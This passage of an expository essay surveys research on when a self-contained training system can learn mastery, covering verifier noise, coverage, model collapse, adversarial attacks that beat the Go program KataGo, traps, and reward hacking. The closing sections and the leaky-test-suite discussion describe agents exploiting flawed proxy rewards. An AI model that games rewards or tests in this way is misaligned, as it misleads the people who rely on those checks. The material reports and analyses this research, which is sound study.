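No game has a growth rate in between. However, the classification covers only the growth rate. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019), the same two researchers warn that the constant multiplying that rate depends on the game and is poorly understood, so an easy game may still take very long to learn.

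Regret counts every mistake made during learning, which suits a spam filter in use. But Schaul's observer can wait and test a copy of the agent after training, when losses from earlier informative actions no longer matter. If the frequencies are steady, a learner that spends most of its rounds on informative actions will eventually identify the best action in a hard game as well as in an easy one. The important boundary for mastery is therefore global observability. Feedback is sufficiently informative, in principle, if the signals taken together allow the agent to work out which of any two serious candidates is better.

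The qualifier "in principle" is needed because the theorem is about the number of rounds, not computing time. According to Balagopalan and colleagues, one general method with the best growth rates has to solve, in every round, an optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. They replace it with simpler rules that keep the same rates, provided the learner has a good way to predict signals from past data.

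### Hopeless games in a closed system

The argument that showed the first hidden-bit game to be hopeless doesn't limit the learner's computing power or the rule it uses to turn past signals into a choice. With more computing power, the learner could play more rounds or think longer about each, but the signals would still be the same whichever value the bit had, as they are for the two identical agents in worlds with different particle masses.

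This holds only if what the agent already has doesn't determine the bit. If the bit records whether some large number is prime, for example, the agent can calculate it without any outside signal. The calculation is a kind of look that takes computing time, as is running a proof checker or a test suite.

Initial knowledge can also make up for missing feedback. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) describes a game with no informative signal that is trivial under one assumption about the possible environments and hopeless under a weaker one. Likewise, if the designers tell the agent that 1 is the more common bit, it can guess 1 every time and needs no feedback.

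Partial monitoring treats each round separately, but most tasks of interest consist of many connected steps. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that move through a series of situations while a separate mechanism, the monitor, determines which rewards they can see. In one example, going up leads to gold and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads either to another snake or to a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which, so it can't learn through practice whether the gold is the best it can do.

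*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, also from 2025, calls a problem solvable if some policy is optimal under every reward function that the agent cannot rule out. A problem is hopeless if every policy is optimal under at least one of them, as happens when the agent never sees any reward. The example with the gold falls in between, because no policy is certain to be optimal but going right is certainly a mistake. Kazemipour and colleagues have their agent assume the worst about any reward it has never managed to see, so it settles for the gold. They prove that it reaches the best policy under this assumption after a limited number of steps. This is a sensible way to act without knowing all the rewards, but if the treasure is there, the observer will not consider the task mastered.

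### Rare, noisy and late feedback

A signal that arrives in one round out of a hundred makes learning about a hundred times slower, but it does not make a solvable problem unsolvable. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes such sparse rewards from unobservable ones. When rewards are sparse, most of them are zero and the agent sees the zeros. When a reward is unobservable, the agent sees nothing, although the reward may be large. It may first have to do something that looks wasteful, such as walking to a button that switches the monitor on. (Whether the agent ever tries a behaviour that earns a rare reward is a matter of coverage.)

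Noise also affects speed, up to a point. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse the training of language models with a verifier that makes mistakes. Let J be the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If p is the model's probability of giving a wrong answer to some question, then in their simplest model p changes at the rate

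dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ measures how much the rewards vary. Only J can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of learning. Suppose that a verifier accepts 90 per cent of correct answers. If it also accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones, J is 0.8. If it accepts 70 per cent of wrong ones, J is 0.2, and in the late stages the model takes four times as long to bring its errors down to a given level. If it accepts 90 per cent of wrong answers, J is zero, and no number of samples gives the model any direction.

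The researchers trained a small language model to write Python programs while adding artificial errors to the verifier's verdicts. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Feedback with a negative J is still informative in the sense of partial monitoring, because a learner that knew J was negative could do the opposite of what the verifier rewarded. The training method follows the reward, so the drop in accuracy is a failure of alignment.

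Artificial errors occur at random, but the errors of a real test suite may not. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with suites that let some faulty programs through but had a positive J overall. As the theory predicts, the share of faulty solutions did not grow in any of the three families it compared. But the share fell in only one family, and in the other two it stayed flat even when training was twice as long. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable group of tasks. The claim that noise only slows learning is therefore less secure for real verifiers, because their average J may look adequate even when their verdicts on particular tasks are of little use.

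Delayed feedback has a similar effect. If each look at the hidden bit took a hundred rounds to produce an answer, the learner would be a hundred rounds behind and would make at most about a hundred extra mistakes if the frequencies were steady. In a long game with one reward at the end, the agent also has to work out which of its moves mattered, so it needs more games. If the delay is longer than the system's whole run, the agent gets no signal.

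### Tasks that rewards cannot express

The observer can put any numbers in a loss matrix. Reinforcement learning usually uses a more restricted signal, a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. The agent tries to maximise the sum of these rewards, usually giving later ones less weight.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that there are some tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the agent's position, no reward function can make the four acceptable policies score higher than all the others.

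A smaller task of the same kind shows why. An agent alternates between two rooms, whatever it does, and each room has a left and a right button. The observer wants it to press left in one room and right in the other, and does not mind which way round. Write V(LR) for the total reward from pressing left in the first room and right in the second, and so on. Then

V(LR) + V(RL) = V(LL) + V(RR)

because each side contains the rewards for all four combinations of room and button exactly once, with the same weights. The two acceptable policies therefore cannot both score higher than the two unacceptable ones.

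Abel and colleagues found such tasks in almost every setting they tried when they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. No reward could express some of these sets, and the proportion of inexpressible sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. But even when a task is expressible in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. This makes it harder to set up a closed system that trains an agent in many environments with one reward.

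The result weakens Schaul's claim less than it may seem to. A reward for always moving left produces an agent that the observer accepts, even though the reward does not convey that the other directions are equally good. In general, designers can reward an agent for following any one acceptable policy, but they would have to know that policy beforehand, which would leave little to learn.

A better remedy is to add the direction of the last move to the state, so that a reward for repeating that direction expresses the whole task. This multiplies the number of states by only about four. Storing the full history would add far more, since there are more than a trillion possible sequences of twenty moves in four directions. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for concentrating on Markov rewards. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out exactly when Markov rewards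 can express three other kinds of task: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

### Goals without a deadline

A goal that is easy to state exactly may still be impossible to learn reliably. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for describing endless sequences of events, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked which goals in this language an agent can learn with a guarantee. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's chance of success comes within any chosen margin ε of the best possible. The number of samples the agent needs may depend on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.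 They proved that such a guarantee is possible only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether the agent has met the goal.

In a version of their example, an agent has two levers and the goal "eventually reach the exit". Each pull of one lever opens the way to the exit with probability p, and each pull of the other drops the agent into a dead end with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. An agent that always pulls the right lever is certain to reach the exit eventually, while one that always pulls the wrong lever never will. The agent can practise and restart as often as it likes, but until a pull has an effect, it can only guess which lever is which.

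After N pulls, the probability that nothing has happened is (1 − p)^N. To be right with probability 1 − δ, the agent needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) pulls. For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 pulls if p is one in a thousand, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent does not know p, no number of pulls fixed in advance is enough. The goal "never enter the dead end" has the same problem. Rare feedback would only slow learning if there were a known lower bound on its probability, but there is no such bound here.

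A deadline solves the problem. Suppose the agent has to get out within 1,000 pulls. If p is one in a million, even 1,000 pulls of the right lever would get the agent out only about once in a thousand attempts, so choosing the wrong lever barely lowers its chance of getting out. If p is large enough for the choice to matter, the agent will soon see one of the levers do something.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, generalise this reply. They prove that an agent can learn an objective with a guarantee if, for any margin, there is some number of steps after which nothing can change the score by more than that margin. Ordinary discounted rewards satisfy this condition. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, everything after the first thousand steps adds less than 0.005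 to a total that can reach 100. The condition also covers discounted "reward machines", which attach a small memory to the reward, so an agent can learn to keep moving in one direction too.

Schaul mostly stays within these limits. The simplest measure of performance in his account is a score that the observer can obtain in finite time, and he assumes that every language game ends. If an observer wants an agent that will never do a certain thing, with no time limit, finite experience in an unknown environment can't guarantee it. The designers could instead tell the agent the smallest probability that any possible event can have, and the agent could use it to calculate how long to practise. They can read that number from the code of a game they programmed themselves, but for the outside world, somebody would have to find it before the system closed.

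## When experience is broad enough

Feedback can rank only the behaviour that an agent tries. For example, an agent might have to open a lock by pressing one of two buttons at each of thirty steps, and find out only at the end whether every press was right. This feedback is always correct, and one successful attempt would reveal the whole answer, so the game is not hopeless in the sense of partial monitoring. But there are 2^30 possible sequences, so an agent that presses buttons at random needs about 1.07 billion attempts, on average, to open the lock once. Each failed attempt rules out only one sequence.

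An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time at each step opens the same lock with probability 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent, so it needs about 24 attempts on average. After the first success, further successes come sooner. Both agents receive perfect feedback and differ only in how often they produce something worth rewarding.

| Chance of being right at each step | Average attempts, 30 steps | Average attempts, 100 steps |
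|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.07 billion | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 80% | 808 | 4.9 billion |
| 90% | 24 | 38,000 |
| 99% | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The figures in the first row grow so fast that each doubling of computing power lets random play handle only one more step. Easing the limits on computing power, which Schaul regards as temporary, would therefore help little. Better feedback would help far more. If the lock buzzed at the first wrong button, each failed attempt would reveal the right button for one step, and any agent with a memory could open the lock within 31 attempts.

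### Measuring coverage

Learning theorists measure coverage by comparing the training data with a target policy, the one the agent ought to learn. For each situation s, they divide the frequency with which the target policy visits s, written d*(s), by the frequency of s in the training data, μ(s). The coverage coefficient is the largest of these ratios:

C = max over s of d*(s)/μ(s)

A perfect player gets past the first step of the lock in every attempt and a random player in half of them, so the ratio of their success rates is 2. The ratio is 4 after two steps and 2^30 when the lock opens. If the agent that is right 90 per cent of the time replaces the random player, the largest ratio is about 24. C is infinite if the target policy visits a situation that never appears in the data.

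*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) applies the same idea to a language model's complete answers. Its coefficient compares the probability that the target policy gives an answer with the probability that the pretrained model gives it. The coefficient is roughly the number of answers you would have to draw from the pretrained model to get a very good one by chance.

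They also distinguish the number of verdicts the learner needs from the computing time it needs, which the lock example treats as one. A learner that samples answers and trains on the verdicts may need about C of each. Methods that seek out informative answers can need far fewer verdicts, even when C is enormous, because they can infer from a modest number of examples which features a good answer must have. But they still have to produce such an answer. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that gets its answers by sampling from the model needs at least about C samples, up to a cap that depends on how far training may take the model from its starting point. Coverage therefore affects the computing time needed more than the amount of feedback.

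The proof covers a simplified model, equivalent to a network in which training can change only the last layer. A learner can also partly avoid the limit if it can return to any unfinished answer and continue from there, because the coverage of single words can then matter instead of the coverage of whole answers. A random player's coefficient for one step of the lock is only 2. However, the learner must then be able to judge how promising an unfinished answer is, and in the lock every unfinished attempt looks the same.

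### Which pretrained models can improve

The coefficient describes the worst case, so a single neglected answer can make it enormous. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a more forgiving measure, the coverage profile:

Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N

Here x is a random prompt, y is an answer drawn from the target policy π, and π̂ is the pretrained model. The profile is the share of the target's answers that the model is at least N times less likely to give than the target is, so a lower value is better.

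Suppose the target policy always answers correctly, while the pretrained model is right one time in ten on 80 per cent of prompts and one time in a million on the rest. The coverage coefficient is a million, even though good performance is within reach on four prompts out of five. The coverage profile is 0.2 for any N from 11 to a million, which corresponds to the remaining fifth of prompts.

Chen, Huang and colleagues connect the profile to best-of-N, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. They prove that best-of-N falls short of the target policy by little more than Cov_M if N is large enough compared with M. In the example, about 100 samples per prompt guarantee a shortfall of at most 21 per cent. Conversely, they prove that for any model and any N, best-of-N falls short by at least half of Cov_2N on some task. Good coverage is therefore sufficient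 for best-of-N to do well, and no method that draws N answers can do well on every task without it.

The result is weaker for reinforcement learning. Earlier studies found that a model's best-of-N performance is a good predictor of its performance after reinforcement learning, and coverage seems to matter there too. But Chen, Huang and colleagues say that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are unclear. In practice, this suggests that reinforcement learning can most easily improve a pretrained model that already gives good answers sometimes on most prompts.

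Next-word prediction error, the usual measure of pretraining, may not identify that model. Suppose a question has answer A in 90 per cent of cases and answer B in the rest, and the model cannot tell which case it is in. A model that gives each answer half of the time has an average prediction loss of 1 bit. Matching the true frequencies reduces the loss to 0.47 bits, but it also lowers the chance that four samples include B from 94 per cent to 34 per cent. Chen, Huang and colleagues saw this happen in small networks that learned to find paths through graphs. Nine tenths of the graphs followed one rule and the rest followed the opposite rule, and the networks could not tell which rule applied. Coverage peaked partway through training, then got worse for the rarer graphs while prediction kept improving.

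Their main theorem, however, shows that next-word prediction tends to produce good coverage as a by-product, because training heavily penalizes a model for assigning almost no probability to something that appears in the data. The bound on coverage also doesn't grow with answer length, as the total prediction error does. But the model can only acquire coverage of what the data contain. It will probably produce correct answers if a tenth of the relevant answers in the data are correct, but pretraining doesn't give it this advantage if none are.

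### Probabilities before and after training

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of coverage by varying it. They prepared three versions of each of four small language models: the unmodified model, one trained to produce a particular film quotation more often, and one trained to avoid it. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the exact quotation.

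| Model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | Trained on the quotation, before | Trained on the quotation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The versions trained to avoid the quotation started at 0.00 per cent and stayed there. Size was no substitute for coverage, since the largest unmodified model never produced the quotation and so never earned a reward. (The researchers describe the Qwen3-1.7B run as a complete failure, although its rate rose to 10 per cent.)

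They then replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one based on how many characters differed between the output and the quotation. Under this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50 per cent. The version that had already learned the quotation did worse than it had under the all-or-nothing reward, probably because near misses received almost as much reward as the exact words.

A second test used a competition problem, which was to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the right answer, 117, in 3.9 per cent of attempts. Training that rewarded only the final answer raised this to 10.2 per cent. When another language model also gave partial credit for each of five steps in the known solution, the rate rose to 92.2 per cent. Some successful solutions combined the steps differently from the worked solution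 the researchers had used elsewhere.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviour that is almost absent from the starting model, but their results support a narrower claim. The models that gained most from the detailed rewards already succeeded 0.5 and 3.9 per cent of the time. When training had suppressed the correct answer to 0 per cent, the model learned some of the intermediate steps from the detailed reward but never got the answer right. The researchers could write the detailed reward only because they knew the solution. Designers of a closed system could do the same for solved problems, but not for problems they want the system to be the first to solve.

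Initial probability alone also does not determine the outcome. With an all-or-nothing reward, one model went from 3.5 to 99.9 per cent on the quotation, while another went from 3.9 to only 10.2 per cent on the mathematics problem. The models and the tasks both differed, so the experiment cannot show which caused the difference in results.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning adds any abilities to a language model. It uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. The trained models did better than the models they started from when k was small, but the starting models caught up as k grew. Yue and colleagues inferred that training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already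 do.

The choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. In an invented example with two problems, the starting model solves the first in 5 per cent of attempts and the second in 0.2 per cent. Training raises the first figure to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero, so average success on a single attempt rises from 2.6 to 45 per cent. But with a thousand attempts at each problem, the starting model solves 93 per cent of the problems on average, while the trained model solves only half. Rewarding frequent successes can displace rare ones, which reduces coverage.

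*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) explains why standard training has trouble getting further. The problems that most require new ways of reasoning are the ones on which every attempt fails, and when every attempt fails, the reward gives no direction. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can extend what the model can solve. It proposes testing this by checking whether the trained model can solve problems that the starting model could not solve within the same large number of attempts.

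*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning does create abilities, by making the model better at simple sub-tasks it can already solve, which it then combines into chains of reasoning it did not produce before. The lock example makes this plausible. If training on short locks raises the accuracy of each step from 90 to 99 per cent, the success rate on a 100-step lock rises from about one in 38,000 to more than one in three. The original agent could already perform each step, but an observer who gave it a thousand attempts at the full lock would almost certainly have concluded that it could not open it.

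The two sides therefore disagree partly about what to call the same change. Given enough attempts, a model will produce any answer that has a probability above zero, so "beyond the starting model" has a clear meaning only for a stated number of attempts. Schaul's claim depends less on the label than on whether each stage of training makes the next one achievable.

The dispute was still open in October 2026, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). Some of the work it reviews favours the view that models have the abilities before reinforcement learning. Base models already check their work and backtrack, and reinforcement learning seems mainly to teach them when to do so. For one family of models, starting the answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. The paper's subtitle attributes the gain to "A Few Decisions the Base Model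 Would Not Make", and in a lock a few such decisions can make the difference between failure and success.

### Losing rare cases

An agent can also lose coverage that it started with. Suppose that one in every thousand texts in a collection describes a rare disease. A model learns the collection's frequencies exactly and writes a thousand new texts, and the next model trains only on those. The probability that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or 37 per cent. If none does, the next model gives the disease a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. If the disease survives the first round, it can still disappear in a later one. After ten generations, the probability that it has disappeared is about 84 per cent.

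This is a simple case of model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* that rare material disappears first. In later generations, the output becomes more uniform until it barely resembles the original data. Repeated sampling causes this even if no critic makes a mistake, much as a rare family name can die out in a small village.

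Keeping the old data limits the drift. Suppose each new batch of a thousand texts joins the collection instead of replacing it. The original description of the disease then remains available for good, although it makes up a shrinking share of the whole. The frequency of the disease in the collection still drifts, but each batch changes it less than the one before. Successive batches add variance in the proportions 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, so the total stays below a fixed limit however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved a result of the same form for linear regression. The error grew in proportion to the number of generations when each generation's data replaced the previous data, but stayed below a fixed limit when the data accumulated. They found the same contrast in experiments with language models and image generators.

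A closed system can use this remedy, since the designers may store the original data inside it. But the stored data do not protect a rare and valuable discovery that the agent makes later, unless the system identifies it as valuable and stores it too. They also do not widen coverage. Schaul expects many different language games to widen it, particularly games between several agents, whose rivalry could produce diverse strategies. He suggests that the designers could include a sample of tasks resembling those the observer cares about, and use it to choose which games to play. Without such a guide, a system that invents its own tasks can drift into useless ones, and a system that proves theorems may find no chain of manageable steps to the theorems that matter.

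### Positions that self-play never reaches

Go is a clean test of coverage because its rules determine who has won, so the feedback is indisputable. Players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly through AlphaZero-style self-play and plays far better than any human.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported that a program that loses to human amateurs could nevertheless beat KataGo. The researchers trained this attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the attacker's own moves as training data. During its search, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo did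 not detect the danger until it was too late. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers learned to carry it out without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

If neither side tends to set up such rings in self-play, the positions hardly ever occur, and the program never learns to judge them. This weakness doesn't show in its record within the system, since each new version may keep beating the last.

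Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In the first, which KataGo's developers had adopted in December 2022, a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08 per cent, started from hand-written ring positions. In the second, the researchers spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker and training the defender against it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small local patches, with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The researchers then trained new attackers. In the results below, "search" means the number of positions the defending program examined before each move. About 64 are enough for superhuman play.

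| Defence | New attacker | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
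| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The original attacker had won 97 per cent of its games against an undefended KataGo at a search of 4,096, so the defences helped. Each defender also learned to beat the attackers it had trained against. But slightly different rings defeated it again, although a human player would find them no harder to handle than the old ones. The "gift" attack was of a different kind. KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Most of the new attackers took little computing power to train, and several took less than a tenth of what had gone into the defender.

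KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local method of judging groups that breaks down on large rings. Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, though they do not rule out that a deeper transformer would do better. They suggest that playing only an opponent of identical strength and habits may discourage exploration.

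These results are consistent with Schaul's claim, because the programs did not meet his condition of coverage. They show that a program can have perfect feedback and vast experience, and play at a superhuman level on average, yet still lack coverage. A closed system could search for its own weaknesses in the same way, because finding the attacks required only the rules of Go, a copy of the defender and computing time. But nine rounds were not enough, and the search for attacks took eighteen times as much computing power as the defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest faster methods of attack, or training against a varied population of opponents.

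KataGo's release notes from May 2026, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list experimental support for training transformers. *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a later announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo has since released a transformer network that plays much more strongly and makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Neither source gives results against ring attacks. The earlier transformer's losses are a reason not to assume that the new network has fixed the weakness, but that program was much weaker than KataGo, so its losses don't show whether the new network is vulnerable.

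### Traps

After a wrong button on the lock or a lost game of Go, the agent can try again, but in other environments a single mistake can end all further learning. Cohen, Catt and Hutter studied such environments in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021). An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in the long run, it does as well as any policy could from the situation it is then in. They proved that an agent with this guarantee in every environment a computer could simulate will, with probability 1, end up destroyed or incapacitated. The proof assumes, roughly, that the real environment never offers the agent nearly perfect rewards that last forever.

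The reasoning starts with a door that the agent has never opened. For all the agent has seen, there could be a fortune behind it. The guarantee covers worlds where the fortune is there, and an agent that never opens the door will fail in them. The agent must therefore keep trying actions as long as it cannot rule out that they are valuable. It cannot stop after any fixed number of attempts, because reaching the fortune might require a longer sequence of actions. If some untried actions are fatal and remain available, the agent will eventually take one. The guarantee still holds even then, because no policy can do better once the agent has been destroyed.

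Exploring less and less often does not necessarily save the agent, because if it still explores enough to find everything, it will also find the traps. Suppose the chance of a fatal experiment is a half on the first day, then a third, then a quarter, and so on. The probability of survival tends to zero, as does the error of a model that mixes in outside data with those weights. If the daily chances are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the probability of survival never falls below a half, but an agent that cuts back so sharply may stop exploring before it finds the fortune.

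Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can always get back to where it was. In a simulated closed system, the designers can make this true by saving the state of the environment and restoring it after every disaster. A fatal action then ends only one episode, and the agent learns to avoid it. Because the agent can try everything, broad coverage is much easier to achieve than in the world. But resetting the environment does not undo changes to the agent. If training has reduced the probability of some useful behaviour to zero, as in the models trained to avoid the quotation, starting a new episode will not bring it back. The designers can also save earlier copies of the agent, but the system then needs some internal sign that the current copy has become worse.

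Resetting the simulation after each failure can teach an agent to take risks that are dangerous outside it. For example, an action might earn one extra point but have a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the episode, at a loss of ten points. In training, the action is worth 0.999 − 0.01 = 0.989 points on average, so the agent learns to take it whenever it can. Outside the simulation, where nobody can restore the earlier state, an agent that takes the action ten thousand times has about a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving.

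The designers could make the simulated penalty much larger, or forbid exploration after release. Either measure helps only with dangers that the simulation contains. The location of the real traps is contingent information, which the agent cannot work out from inside the simulation, and without exploration it cannot learn safely about the traps the designers left out. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Its guarantee is more modest, that its performance approaches the mentor's. Mentee also needs the mentor to know already how to avoid the traps, and it must receive the mentor's actions while it learns, so it is not a closed system.

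## When feedback is aligned with its purpose

An agent that has tried everything will still learn the wrong behaviour if its reward favours it. Schaul indicates in passing that aligned feedback should never rank a behaviour the observer prefers below one the observer likes less. Feedback that gave every behaviour the same score would meet this condition, so feedback must also be informative.

Other writers mean different things by alignment. In the table, a policy's true score is the observer's assessment of it, and its proxy score is the reward it earns in training.

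| Sense of "aligned" | What it requires | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Same ordering | The two scores rank every pair of policies alike | Any rise in the proxy score is real progress |
| Same optimum | Every policy with the highest proxy score also has the highest true score | Mastery, if training reaches the optimum |
| Agreement along the path | The true score rises as training raises the proxy score | Progress from this starting point with this learning method |
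| Correlation | The two scores tend to rise together in ordinary behaviour | Nothing, once the agent behaves differently |

Mastery doesn't require the proxy to rank every policy in the same order as the observer, because mistakes about policies the agent never considers do no harm. It would be enough for the two to share an optimum if the learner always reached it, but real training stops short. Suppose that a correct proof scores 100 with both the proxy and the observer, while a forgery scores 99 with the proxy and nothing with the observer. Both give the correct proof the highest score, yet an agent that comes within 1 per cent of the highest proxy score may be worthless. Schaul's claim therefore requires the proxy and the observer to agree along the path that training takes, up to a level the observer would call mastery.

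Designers can't inspect that path before the system has run. They would therefore like a guarantee that holds for any path.

### The theorem on reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out what such a guarantee would take. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

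J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the policies' average total rewards under the two functions. If there is no such pair, the functions are unhackable, and no increase in one can ever lower the other. This is Schaul's test, applied to whole policies.

Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions, A, B and C, with true rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy gives them 0, 1 and 1. The proxy misses the difference between B and C but doesn't reverse the order of any two actions, so it seems to pass the test. However, it can reverse the order of two strategies if the agent is allowed to choose at random.

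| Policy | True score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 1 | 1 |
| Always C | 2 | 1 |
| C three times in four, otherwise A | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The observer prefers the mixture to B, but the proxy scores B higher. The same is true of any mixture of A and C that includes C more than half the time but not always. An agent that moved from the mixture to B would raise its reward but do worse by the observer's standard.

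Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly unavoidable in any environment with finitely many states and actions. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same score, they must rank all the policies in the set identically. Schaul's mild-sounding test therefore amounts to the strictest sense of alignment when it is applied to all policies.

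The reason is geometrical. A policy's score is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it. If you plot policies by those frequencies, the score under each reward function rises at a constant rate in one direction. Unless two reward functions rise in exactly the same direction, some small change of policy raises the score under one and lowers it under the other. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies to the set of all nearly optimal policies and to the set of all nearly deterministic ones, because both sets leave room for a small change in any direction.

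With a finite list of policies, that step may be impossible. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe. A proxy that rewards only the attic is not, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that rewards all three equally is safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, above cleaning only the kitchen.

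For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues prove that a safe but imperfect proxy always exists. They start from the true reward and change it gradually until two policies tie for the first time. At that point the proxy has lost a distinction but reversed none. (A later paper, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), adds a condition they had overlooked, which excludes, for example, a list of only two policies. Any proxy for two policies ranks them correctly, reverses them or treats them as equal.)

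A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, so this exception covers agents limited to those policies. It doesn't cover a language model that samples its answers. Most training also adjusts probabilities a little at a time, so even an agent that ends up with a fixed choice in every situation will have passed through mixtures of choices during training.

### How often a flawed proxy does harm

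Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", because it counts any reversal, however small or unlikely to be found in training. A robot learning to wash dishes will not find a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward undervalues one. They also stress that a hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to hacking.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often optimising a proxy reward eventually lowers the true reward. They generated thousands of small environments, such as grids and trees, with random true rewards and proxies at various distances from them. As they optimised the proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate for real systems, but the experiments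 without a drop show that training can go well with a proxy that fails the strict test.

In the three-action example, whether training on the flawed proxy raises or lowers the true score can depend on where the agent starts. Policy gradient, the usual way of training language models with rewards, increases an action's probability more when its reward is further above the current average and when the agent already takes it more often. If the agent starts by choosing A 20 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 60 per cent, training favours C, and the true score rises from 1.4. If it starts at 1, 80 and 19 per cent, B becomes more probable, A and C become less probable, and the true score falls slightly from 1.18.

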